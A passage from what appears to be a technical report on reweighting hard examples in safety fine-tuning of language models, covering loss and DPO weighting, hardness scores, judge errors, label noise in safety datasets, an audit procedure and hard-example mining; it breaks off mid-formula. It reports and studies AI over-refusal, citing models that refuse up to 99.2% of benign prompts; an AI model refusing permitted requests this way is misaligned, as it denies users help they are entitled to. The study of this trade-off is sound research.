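# Reweighting hard examples in safety fine-tuning, and the risk of overfitting to outliers

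## What reweighting is and what safety fine-tuning trains

In safety fine-tuning, a developer building a chat model trains a language model further on examples of safe behaviour. Most of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal or a safe answer for the model to imitate. Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. Usually the examples the model still gets wrong count for more and the ones it has mastered count for less, so that training concentrates on the remaining failures. The risk is that some of those failures come from faulty data, such as a garbled prompt or a wrong target response, and a rule that uses only the model's error will give those examples more weight too.

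### The loss on one example

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest scheme, a training example has two parts, a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on the example is

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the $t$-th token of the target after the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Each training step moves $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Harm appears nowhere in the formula. The model comes to refuse because the targets are refusals, and it picks up the errors in the targets the same way.

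Safety examples are usually a small part of the fine-tuning data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a model like LLaMA became substantially safer when safety examples made up 3% of that data, or a few hundred demonstrations. Too many made it refuse harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach, with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, rejected more than 75%.

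A target does not have to be a flat refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning stage that penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity and rewards helpfulness in outputs that comply with the policy.

Much safety data comes as pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe ($y^+$) and one unsafe ($y^-$). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for preferences of any sort, trains on such pairs with the loss

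$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The margin $m$ is positive when training has shifted the model towards the safe response more than towards the unsafe one.

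DPO already contains a form of reweighting. The gradient of its loss includes the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly. At the start of training, the model equals its frozen copy, so $m$ is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5. The factor falls to about 0.05 for a pair that reaches $m = 3$ and rises to about 0.95 for a pair at $m = -3$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor. The factor stays below 1, so it can't more than double a pair's starting weight. The schemes covered in this report add a second, explicit weight.

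### Two error rates, and coverage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful response. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. Both rates need a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model that labels each response. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) used the majority vote of three safety classifiers for ASR and one of the three for refusals.

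Neither rate is very informative alone. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but, as Gupta and colleagues remark, also has zero utility. Some real training runs come close to this. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes a baseline that fine-tunes six models on refusals alone, separately for five categories of harm, with about 700 examples each time. The thirty resulting models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of benign ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have passed models that refused too many benign prompts to be deployed.

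Refusal rates for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that look alarming also tend to move together. Lu and colleagues saw both rise together during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a different intervention, rewriting the most influential training responses to be safer. Refusal grew much stronger on several safety benchmarks, but the score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with suspicious wording, fell noticeably.

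A third quantity is coverage, the number of distinct kinds of harmful request that the trained model handles safely, including kinds absent from the training data. A single ASR may not reveal it. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sorted the prompts in their training set and in three public benchmarks by category of harm. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training set but 39% of the benchmark prompts. Malware and cyberattacks alone made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the benchmark prompts. A model can therefore do well on the average training example despite having trained little on categories that make up a large part of the test.

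### Weights and sampling

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, of either type above. The weighted loss over $N$ examples is

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

Ordinary average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, is the case in which every $w_i$ equals $1/N$.

A developer can get the same effect by leaving the losses alone and changing how often each example turns up. Suppose the training program draws example $i$ with probability $w_i$ and takes its plain gradient. The expected gradient is then

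$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell_i] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = \nabla L_w(\theta),$$

with the weights held fixed for that step. Multiplying one example's loss by ten and putting ten copies of it in the pile are the same thing in expectation. They differ in noise: under uniform sampling a heavy example arrives seldom and gives the model a large push when it does, whereas resampling spreads that push over many ordinary steps.

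Unequal sampling can leave the training objective unchanged. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) describes an older method that samples examples with large gradients more often, then scales those gradients down to compensate. This still estimates the ordinary average gradient, but with less noise. Reweighting for safety deliberately omits the compensation, so it minimises a different function and can produce a different final model.

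### Why anyone upweights

Most safety examples are easy or soon become easy. Gupta and colleagues gave 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained for safety, and sampled 64 responses, or rollouts, to each. The model produced no harmful rollouts on 2,607 of the prompts. It produced some on another 2,388, but the harmful rate (the share of rollouts that the judges label harmful) was below 5% for 741 of those and 80% or more for only 115.

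Examples that the model already handles well have low loss and small gradients, so they add little to an update. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019) confirmed this in experiments on image classifiers. These examples still take up places in every batch. If 2% of the safety examples remain unsolved and each batch holds 32 safety examples, slightly more than half of all batches contain no unsolved example. The general instruction data in the mix also keeps producing sizeable gradients, because an ordinary question has many good answers and the model cannot predict which one the target uses. As a result, the average gradient carries very little information about the remaining failures. Giving the unsolved examples ten times the sampling weight of the solved ones raises their share of the sampled safety examples from 2% to about 17%, or five or six per batch.

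Reweighting hard examples is decades older than language models. Boosting, a family of methods from the 1990s that includes AdaBoost, its best-known member, combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by making each new classifier concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Computer vision adopted the idea because an object detector sees an enormous number of empty image regions, which outweigh the few that matter if all are given equal weight in training. Online hard-example mining, which Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick published in 2016, directed the updates to the regions that the detector currently misjudged, and focal loss followed a year later with a smoother version. Gupta and colleagues cite the 2016 method as the model for their own work on safety data, which uses whole prompts in place of image regions. The analogy is imperfect because people often disagree about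 whether a request deserves a refusal but seldom about whether an image region contains a bicycle.

### What a high loss can mean

A hard example is a training example on which the current model has a high loss or often behaves unsafely. The two don't always occur together, since a model that declines politely in words unlike the target's has a high loss even though its answer is acceptable. When the model's answer does conflict with the target, the example can still be any of four quite different things.

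A hard example can be *rare but valid*. Suppose a user writes as a ghost in a Victorian play and asks, in rhyming couplets, how to get through the neighbour's front door without a key. The target response stays in character and declines. Few of the model's training examples are in verse, and it explains how to open the lock. More training on this example would help, because the target is correct and other people will make requests in verse.

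An example can be hard because it is *ambiguous under the policy*. Suppose a parent asks how to read the messages on a sixteen-year-old's phone. The policy forbids covert surveillance but allows advice to parents, so one annotator writes a refusal and another writes instructions. If the data contain both answers equally often, the lowest loss the model can reach at the point where the answers diverge is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which it gets by giving each answer a probability of one half. Giving one of the two examples extra weight pushes the model toward that answer, even though nobody has decided which answer the policy requires.

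A third possibility is that the example is *mislabelled*. Suppose someone asks for the best way to shoot a wedding at dusk, and the target is a refusal because a keyword filter flagged the word "shoot". The better the model understands the question, the higher its loss on that target. Upweighting the example directly trains the model to over-refuse. Kumar and colleagues found that such errors are common enough to matter in two widely used public safety datasets.

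An example can also be beyond what the model can learn. Suppose a user pastes in forty pages of spreadsheet macros and asks the assistant to tidy them up, but one line on page thirty secretly forwards a colleague's e-mail to an outside address. In the target response, the assistant points out the line and declines to keep it. A small model cannot follow the code that far, so it can lower its loss only by memorising this prompt or by treating long macros in general as suspicious, neither of which the developer wanted.

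All four produce the same high loss, but only the first clearly should get more weight. The ambiguous example needs a policy decision, the mislabelled one needs a correction, and the macros need a more capable model.

Mindermann and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and at each step kept only the examples with the highest loss. On the clean data, this reached a final accuracy of 90%, against 87% for uniform sampling. When they switched a random 10% of the labels, accuracy fell to 85% with uniform sampling and to 28% with selection by loss. The earlier workshop paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021), explains that at that level of noise the high-loss points are overwhelmingly the ones with switched labels. The test is severe because the program kept only about a tenth of each large batch, so the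 wrong labels alone could nearly fill the selection. A gentler weighting would do less damage but would still favor mislabeled examples.

Cleaning the labels would not be enough. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the hardest pairs in general preference data, not safety data, made models worse. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not restore performance, and the paper concluded that label noise was not the main cause. That conclusion is a little hasty, because reversing all the labels in a group helps only if most of them are wrong, so the test would have missed a sizeable minority of errors. The paper's comparison across model sizes is better evidence that model capacity was a limit. The best share of the data to train on, starting with the easiest pairs, rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one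 with 14 billion.

It is even harder to tell a rare but valid example from an outlier. An outlier is an example far from the cases the developer means the model to handle, whether it is mislabelled, garbled or a one-off adversarial prompt. Mindermann and colleagues argue that unusual points deserve less attention, other things being equal, because few points like them will appear at test time. The argument holds when the test data come from the same source as the training data. But in safety work, some prompts come from people looking for whatever the training missed, so a kind of request that is rare in the training set may be common in an attack.

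## Scoring how hard an example is and checking its label

A reweighting rule starts from a score for each example. Researchers have used at least five such scores, which require very different amounts of computation. Training already computes the loss, while the most direct measure of unsafe behaviour requires hundreds of thousands of sampled responses. Every one of these scores also rises for reasons unrelated to hardness.

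### Loss on the target

The simplest score is the loss $\ell_i$. Training already computes it for the examples in the current batch, and one extra forward pass over the data gives it for the whole dataset.

Because the loss is a sum over tokens, long targets score higher than short ones. If the model gives every target token a probability of 0.7, a 10-token refusal has a loss of 3.6 and a 200-token safe answer has a loss of 71. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but can hide the decision to refuse, which often depends on the first word or two. Suppose a 200-token refusal opens with "Sorry", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 199 tokens 0.9. The model would start its response this way only 1% of the time, yet the average loss is 0.13, close to the 0.11 it would be if "Sorry" also had a probability of 0.9. A developer who scores refusals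 by loss should look at the opening tokens separately.

The DPO loss can't distinguish hard pairs from easy ones before training begins, because every margin is zero and every loss is $\log 2$. The developer has to train the model for a while first, and by then it may have memorised some of the pairs.

In either form, the loss confuses hardness with a wrong target or with a correct one in unfamiliar words.

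### Harmful rate

Gupta and colleagues score a prompt by what the model does with it and need no target. Over $K$ rollouts $r_1, \ldots, r_K$, the harmful rate under a majority vote of three judges is

$$\mathrm{hr}(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least two judges label } r_k \text{ harmful}\right].$$

They set $K$ to 64 and sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. The judges were WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3, three language models that other groups had fine-tuned to moderate conversations. Scoring 5,000 prompts takes 320,000 rollouts and 960,000 verdicts. The scores hold only for the model that was sampled, so the run must be repeated for a different model or after further training changes the same one.

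The yield was similar for the two models tested, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Percentages in the table are shares of the eligible pool, which is every prompt with a harmful rate strictly between 0 and 1.

| Harmful rate | Prompts, 8B model | Prompts, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dropped) | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| above 0, below 5% | 741 (31.0%) | 700 (28.1%) |
| 5–10% | 502 (21.0%) | 465 (18.7%) |
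| 10–20% | 339 (14.2%) | 360 (14.5%) |
| 20–40% | 370 (15.5%) | 406 (16.3%) |
| 40–60% | 197 (8.2%) | 267 (10.7%) |
| 60–80% | 124 (5.2%) | 174 (7.0%) |
| 80% or more, below 100% | 115 (4.8%) | 116 (4.7%) |
| 100% (dropped) | 5 | 8 |
| Eligible | 2,388 | 2,488 |

Training has nothing to correct on a prompt that scores 0. The method takes its targets from the model's own harmless rollouts, so a prompt that scores 1 has no targets. Only a handful of prompts score 1, but they are the model's worst failures. To make them usable, Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model with stronger safety training write a safe response. The target model would then rewrite it in its own style, and the same judges would filter the result.

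The cut at 0 is less clean, because a prompt with a true rate of 1% harmful responses will show none in 64 rollouts about 53% of the time. The 2,607 dropped prompts therefore probably include some that would succeed for a user who kept trying. Sampling error also affects the ranking of prompts with higher rates. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error with 64 rollouts is nearly 4 percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little.

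The harmful rate also doesn't measure severity, so a prompt that elicits crude jokes half the time scores the same as one that elicits working malware half the time. Gupta and colleagues propose adding both the severity and the variety of the harmful responses to the score. They include variety because many distinct harmful answers may indicate a broader failure than one answer repeated.

### How judge errors distort the harmful rate

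Gupta and colleagues give no error rate for their judges. The calculation that follows is not theirs and uses assumed rates. Suppose a single judge calls a harmless response harmful 1% of the time, independently on each rollout. A prompt that never breaks the model still shows at least one "harmful" rollout with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47.$$

Nearly half of the prompts that the model handles perfectly would enter the eligible pool. A majority vote of three independent judges reduces the error rate per rollout to $3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$, and the chance of at least one error in 64 rollouts to about 2%.

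But the judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three are language models trained for much the same task and reading the same strange role-plays. Suppose that all three misclassify the same 0.5% of harmless rollouts, and that each independently misclassifies another 0.5%. The majority is then wrong on slightly more than 0.5% of harmless rollouts, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 rises to about 28%. If the judges share all their errors, the chance is 47%, the same as with a single judge.

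The published distribution is consistent with this. In the easier half of the eligible pool on the 8B model, 39% of the prompts, or about 466, had exactly one harmful rollout. If the 2,607 prompts at 0 are truly safe, an error rate of 0.28% in the judges' majority vote would be enough to produce all 466. That is about nine times the rate for independent judges with a 1% error each, and about half the rate in the example with shared errors. The single harmful rollouts could therefore be mostly judge errors or mostly real harmful responses. Gupta and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training only on the harder half of the pool, where the harmful rate is at least 9.4% on the 8B model and 12.5% on the 3B model. The problem would remain under a rule that gives extra weight to every prompt with a harmful rate above zero.

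Judges also miss harm, and those errors do more damage at the other end of the scale. Kumar and colleagues compared their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human annotators on 200 responses, half of which the judge had called safe and half unsafe. The judge agreed with the annotators on 93%, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses it had called safe. Llama-Guard-2, a predecessor of one of the judges that Gupta and colleagues used, agreed with the annotators on 84.5%, and the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. The sample was deliberately balanced, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary data, but an error rate of 1% looks optimistic in comparison.

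Harmful responses that the judges miss can become targets, because Gupta and colleagues pick each prompt's target at random from the rollouts that the judges did not call harmful. Suppose the judges miss one harmful response in ten. If a prompt draws harmful responses 95% of the time, 100 rollouts will include an average of 5 safe responses and 9.5 harmful ones that pass as safe, so about two-thirds of the candidate targets are harmful. For a prompt that draws harmful responses 5% of the time, the share is about half a percent. Weighting by hardness therefore gives the most weight to the prompts whose targets are most likely to be harmful.

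### Validation loss and learned step

A different kind of score asks whether the rest of the dataset teaches the model to get this example right. Gao and colleagues split their preference pairs at random into two halves, train a model on each half with DPO, and measure each pair's loss under the model that did not train on it:

$$\mathrm{VL}_i = -\log \sigma\big(m_i(\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the DPO margin of pair $i$ and $\hat\theta$ are the parameters after training on the other half. They repeat the split three times and average the three losses for each pair. That takes six training runs on half the data, or as much training as three full runs, before the real run begins.

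They use this as a cheaper stand-in for the learned step, the point in training after which the model reliably prefers the right response:

$$\mathrm{LS}_i = \min\{\,t : m_i(\theta_s) > \delta \ \text{ for all } s > t\,\}, \qquad \delta = 0.4.$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the parameters after $s$ updates. Computing it exactly requires testing every held-out pair after every update. Gao and colleagues did this for 300 test pairs, across four models with ten training subsets each, in runs of up to 948 steps. The models learned the pairs in a similar order from run to run. The average learned step and the average validation loss ranked the pairs very similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

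They take the stable order as evidence that difficulty is a real property of the examples. That seems right, but it is of limited help in choosing what to upweight, since a pair with its labels swapped would also come late in every run. Validation loss is good at picking out such pairs. A model trained on the other half of the data learns the correct preference, so its loss on the swapped pair is high. But the loss is also high when the other half contains nothing like the pair, for example when the pair features the only burglar in the dataset who speaks in couplets. The score therefore can't distinguish wrong labels from rare examples, or either of these from pairs that are too difficult for the model.

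### Preference alignment margin

Kumar and colleagues wanted a difficulty score for pairs that needs no training at all. They have the starting model write one response $\hat y_i$ to the prompt, then use a small sentence encoder to turn that response, the safe response and the unsafe response into vectors, or embeddings. The score compares the angles between them:

$$a_i = \cos\big(e(\hat y_i), e(y_i^+)\big) - \cos\big(e(\hat y_i), e(y_i^-)\big).$$

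A large positive $a_i$ means the model's answer resembles the safe response, so the pair is easy. A low or negative value means the pair is hard. Staged-Competence, the paper's training method, uses this score to order the pairs from easy to hard. Scoring each pair requires generating one response and computing three embeddings.

The harmful rate would have suited their setting badly. They started with models whose safety training others had removed, and these models gave harmful responses to 73–94% of the prompts on three benchmarks. Most training prompts would probably have had a harmful rate near 1, making them hard to separate by that score, whereas the cosine margin still spreads them out.

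It spreads them by text similarity, which depends on topic and style as well as safety. Suppose the unsafe response explains how to open a lock, the safe response is a one-line refusal, and the model writes three paragraphs on why it won't help and how to find a locksmith. The model's answer may well be more similar to the explanation than to the refusal, in which case the pair counts as hard even though the model behaved well.

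This encoder can place texts with the same meaning some distance apart. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had several people describe in one sentence what the writer of a prompt wanted. Descriptions of the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of only 0.62 under the same encoder. The encoder also cuts off its input at 256 tokens. Kumar and colleagues expect little harm from this because the part that matters for safety usually comes early, but the encoder would still miss a response that starts with a disclaimer and turns harmful after the cutoff. The ranking also relies on a single sampled response per prompt, so sampling again could move a pair up or down.

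### Forgetting counts

An example may also be hard in the sense that the model learns it and then loses it. Let $c_{i,t}$ be 1 if the model handles example $i$ correctly at check $t$ and 0 otherwise. With $T$ checks, the forgetting count is

$$f_i = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[c_{i,t-1} = 1 \text{ and } c_{i,t} = 0\right].$$

Researchers first used such counts on image classifiers, which are trained with many passes over the same data. For a language model, an example could count as correct if its DPO margin is positive or if the judges rate a rollout as safe. Each training pass already computes the margin, while rollouts take as much compute as they do for the harmful rate.

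Safety fine-tuning is usually too short for the forgetting count to be very informative. Kumar and colleagues train their standard DPO model for five epochs (passes over the data), which allows a count of two at most. Gupta and colleagues train for one, so a developer would have to add separate checks to get a count. An example that the model never learns has a count of zero, the same as one that it never forgets, so it has to be recorded separately. Random sampling also inflates the count. If the model answers a prompt harmfully half the time and each check uses one rollout, the count will rise at a quarter of the checks on average, even when the model is not changing.

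### What the labels mean in two public datasets

No score can distinguish a wrong label from a hard case, so someone has to check the labels. Kumar and colleagues examined two standard preference datasets for safety training, PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs). They had GPT-4o-mini judge each response separately as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. They kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

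The judge found 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) remained.

A label can be correct by its dataset's standard and still be wrong for teaching refusals, so the 88% is not a rate of label noise. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators marked the *safer* of two responses, which can still be harmful if the other is worse. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in HH-RLHF often means less helpful. In one of their examples, a request for a senator's home address, the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected response is a refusal.

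The sizes of the other three groups can be calculated by subtraction, using the pairs that passed the filter and the published shares of unsafe chosen responses (82.2% and 6.6%) and safe rejected responses (2.1% and 87.2%).

| Verdict on chosen / rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
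| unsafe / safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the bottom row contains pairs whose labels this judge considers reversed, and that row is tiny. Kumar and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted". Most of its pairs contain two harmful responses, while most pairs in HH-RLHF contain two safe ones.

Those pairs still cause trouble for safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response of an unsafe/unsafe pair teaches the model to produce harmful content. DPO teaches it to favour one harmful response over another, and *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) warned that this can reinforce harmful content. The paper also pointed out that DPO's built-in weighting works poorly when the two responses barely differ. If the model can't separate them, the margin stays near zero and the gradient factor near 0.5, while the factor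 for clearer pairs falls towards zero. Uninformative pairs then make up a growing share of the update, and any explicit weight on high loss increases their share further.

The cleaned dataset is not fully clean either. In the human check, 13 of the 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini labeled safe were harmful. That check used benchmark responses rather than these datasets, so the rate may not carry over, but if it did, about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen responses would be harmful. The share is likely higher among the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where most chosen responses were harmful before filtering. The filter also checked only responses, not prompts. Kumar and colleagues later used GPT-4o-mini to sort the training prompts by category, and 10.6% went into a group for other requests and those not clearly harmful. Some of these may be harmless questions whose target is a refusal.

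### Relabelling the uncertain prompts in WildGuardMix

Having people relabel the examples that a model finds hard gives a better idea of how often the original labels are wrong. Ferrao and colleagues worked with WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts marked harmful or safe. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of its English training data, ran them on the rest, and selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. After quality filtering, 1,275 distinct prompts remained.

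The students' new labels differed from the old ones on 27.5% of the prompts. Of all the prompts, 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% went from harmful to safe. A developer who writes training targets from the old labels would teach the model to comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

Disagreement was higher on adversarial prompts, which hide their aim behind role-play or some other framing and made up 70.1% of the selection. The students changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues describe these as shares of the prompts that the dataset had marked safe, but they appear to be shares of all prompts in each group, since $0.701 \times 18.7 + 0.299 \times 7.0 \approx 15.2$. If so, the students overturned more than 18.7% of the "safe" labels on adversarial prompts.

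The error rate across all of WildGuardMix is surely lower than 27.5%, because Ferrao and colleagues picked the prompts where their classifiers were unsure. But this biased sample is the relevant one for reweighting, because a developer who upweights the most uncertain examples would be upweighting a similar set.

Not all of the changed labels were mistakes, either. When several students labelled the same prompt, their agreement on whether it was harmful or safe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They marked a request for an insult about a hairy back as completely harmful, though many policies would allow it. Still, the new labels seem somewhat better than the old ones. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same safety classifier on the same prompts, replacing the old labels with the new ones raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from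 0.800 to 0.811.

These errors may also affect the harmful rate. Gupta and colleagues used WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, as one of three judges on long adversarial prompts. If its training labels were least reliable on such prompts, its verdicts may be too. Its errors would then recur on all 64 rollouts of a prompt it misinterprets, which a model of independent errors does not account for.

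### Removing a few suspect pairs

Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, tested how removing suspect labels affects training. They used MD-Judge to estimate the probability that each response was safe in the 26,872 pairs of their version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They then removed the 577 pairs (2.1%) in which the rejected response scored more than 0.25 above the chosen one. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO for helpfulness, they ran DPO for safety on either the full or the reduced data.

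Under identical settings, training on the reduced data produced a clearly safer model. Tran and colleagues plot the gain for adult content, where earlier models had been weakest. The gain also appeared when measured with Llama Guard 3, which was not used in the cleaning, so the model was not merely learning to score well on MD-Judge.

DPO's own weighting is a plausible reason why 2% of the pairs matter so much. Suppose that late in training the correctly labelled pairs have reached a margin of 3 and the wrongly labelled ones are at −3. Their gradient factors are then about 0.05 and 0.95, so the wrongly labelled 2.1% receive about 30% of the total weight, even without an added rule that favours hard examples. These margins are illustrative and were not measured in the experiment.

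Cleaning the data made the model safer but somewhat less helpful, much as weakening the penalty for departing from the original model did. When Tran and colleagues plotted safety against helpfulness for many training settings, models trained on the full and reduced data mostly lay along the same curve. They compared the reduced data only with the full data, not with data missing 577 random pairs, though removing a random 2% would probably change little.

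The method of choosing which pairs to relabel or remove probably matters more than the number chosen. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of their pairs and gained nothing. Tran and colleagues used a separate judge to find pairs that looked wrong and removed 2% of their data. The datasets and goals differ, so the comparison is loose, but it supports using evidence other than the hardness score to find label errors.

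### Auditing the hardest examples before weighting them

None of these groups tested a full audit, but their results suggest how a developer could run one.

1. Write down what a correct target is. For refusal training, it should be safe by the policy, and not just safer than an alternative. In preference data, apply that standard to each response separately, then set aside the pairs in which both responses are safe or both unsafe.

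2. Score the examples in two ways, once with the target and once without it. Loss and harmful rate make a useful combination. If the loss is high but the harmful rate is near zero, the model already behaves safely and disagrees with the target, as in the case of the wedding photographer whose target was a refusal. If the harmful rate is high but the loss is low, the target resembles the model's own harmful answers and may be harmful itself. When both are high, the example may be a real failure or a case that the policy leaves open.

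3. Look for conflicts between labels from different sources. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, gives an example from Anthropic's red-teaming data. A transcript with instructions for a Molotov cocktail had a human rating that Liu reads as "rarely harmful", next to a negative automatic score for harmlessness. An automatic detector found it. Liu also recommends a separate audit for labels made by models, since people and models make different mistakes.

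4. Test the bottom of the range again. For prompts with one harmful rollout in 64, draw another 64. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 64 will show at least one more about 63% of the time, whereas a chance error by three independent judges will recur about 2% of the time. Have a person read the rollouts that the judges flagged, because a judge that misreads a particular prompt will do so again.

5. Have people read a sample of the hardest examples and a random sample of the rest. Two annotators should label each one without seeing its score or its original label, and they should be able to answer that the policy doesn't settle the case. With 200 hard examples, an error rate of 20% comes with a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix took a median of 57 seconds per prompt. At that pace, two readings of 400 examples take about 13 hours, and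 longer if the annotators must also read long responses.

6. Check the targets of the prompts with the highest harmful rates one by one. There are few of them (115 at 80% or more on the 8B model), their targets are the most likely to be harmful, and they will carry the largest weights.

7. Correct the wrong labels, pass the annotators' split votes on ambiguous cases to whoever writes the policy, and upweight only the valid failures. Before removing any of the rest, count the removals by category of harm, since a category with only thirty examples can disappear without any visible effect on the average.

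## Rules that turn hardness into weights

Each rule below converts a measure of hardness, usually the loss, into a weight for every example. Even a careful audit leaves some wrong labels in the data, and the rules differ widely in how much weight they give to those mislabeled examples.

An invented dataset of 1,000 safety examples makes the rules easy to compare. Of these examples, 900 are easy, with a loss of 0.1 each, 80 are hard but valid, with a loss of 1.5 each, and 20 are mislabelled, with a loss of 4.0 each. For simplicity, each example is a single decision, so the model gives the target a probability of $p = e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss. That is 0.90 for an easy example, 0.22 for a hard valid one and 0.02 for a mislabelled one. With equal weights, the mislabelled examples have 2% of the total weight.

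If a rule never lowers the weight as the loss rises, it gives a mislabelled example at least as much weight as a hard valid one. The 20 mislabelled examples then get at least a quarter of the total weight given to the 80 valid ones. No settings can bring that ratio below a quarter, and poor settings can make it much higher.

### Training only on the worst examples

Online hard-example mining is the bluntest of these rules. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, applied it to image regions as follows:

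1. Run the current model on a large set of candidates and record each loss.
2. Sort the candidates by loss and keep the $k$ highest.
3. Compute gradients for those $k$ only, and update the model.
4. Draw new candidates and start again.

Each of the $k$ examples kept has weight $1/k$, and every other candidate has weight zero. If $k$ is 100 and the candidates are the whole invented dataset, the rule keeps all 80 hard valid examples and all 20 mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled share is 20%. At $k = 50$, the share is 40%. Shrivastava and colleagues kept 128 regions out of about 4,000. Keeping the same fraction of the invented dataset would leave 32 examples, of which 20 (62.5%) would be mislabelled.

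The method also takes more computation for text. Scoring every region of an image adds little because the regions share most of the computation, but separate prompts share almost none. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring 4,000 prompts to train on 128 would take roughly ten times as much as the training itself.

Overlapping regions tend to have similar losses, so without a correction, near-copies would fill the top of the list. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore take the region with the highest loss, delete the lower-loss regions that largely overlap it, and repeat. Safety data needs a similar step. If forty prompts use the same jailbreak template with different requests, they may all enter the top 100. A developer could remove most of them by comparing embeddings.

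Worst-fraction training gives the same idea a precise objective. Its technical name is conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst-weighted version of the data instead of the average. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N},\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

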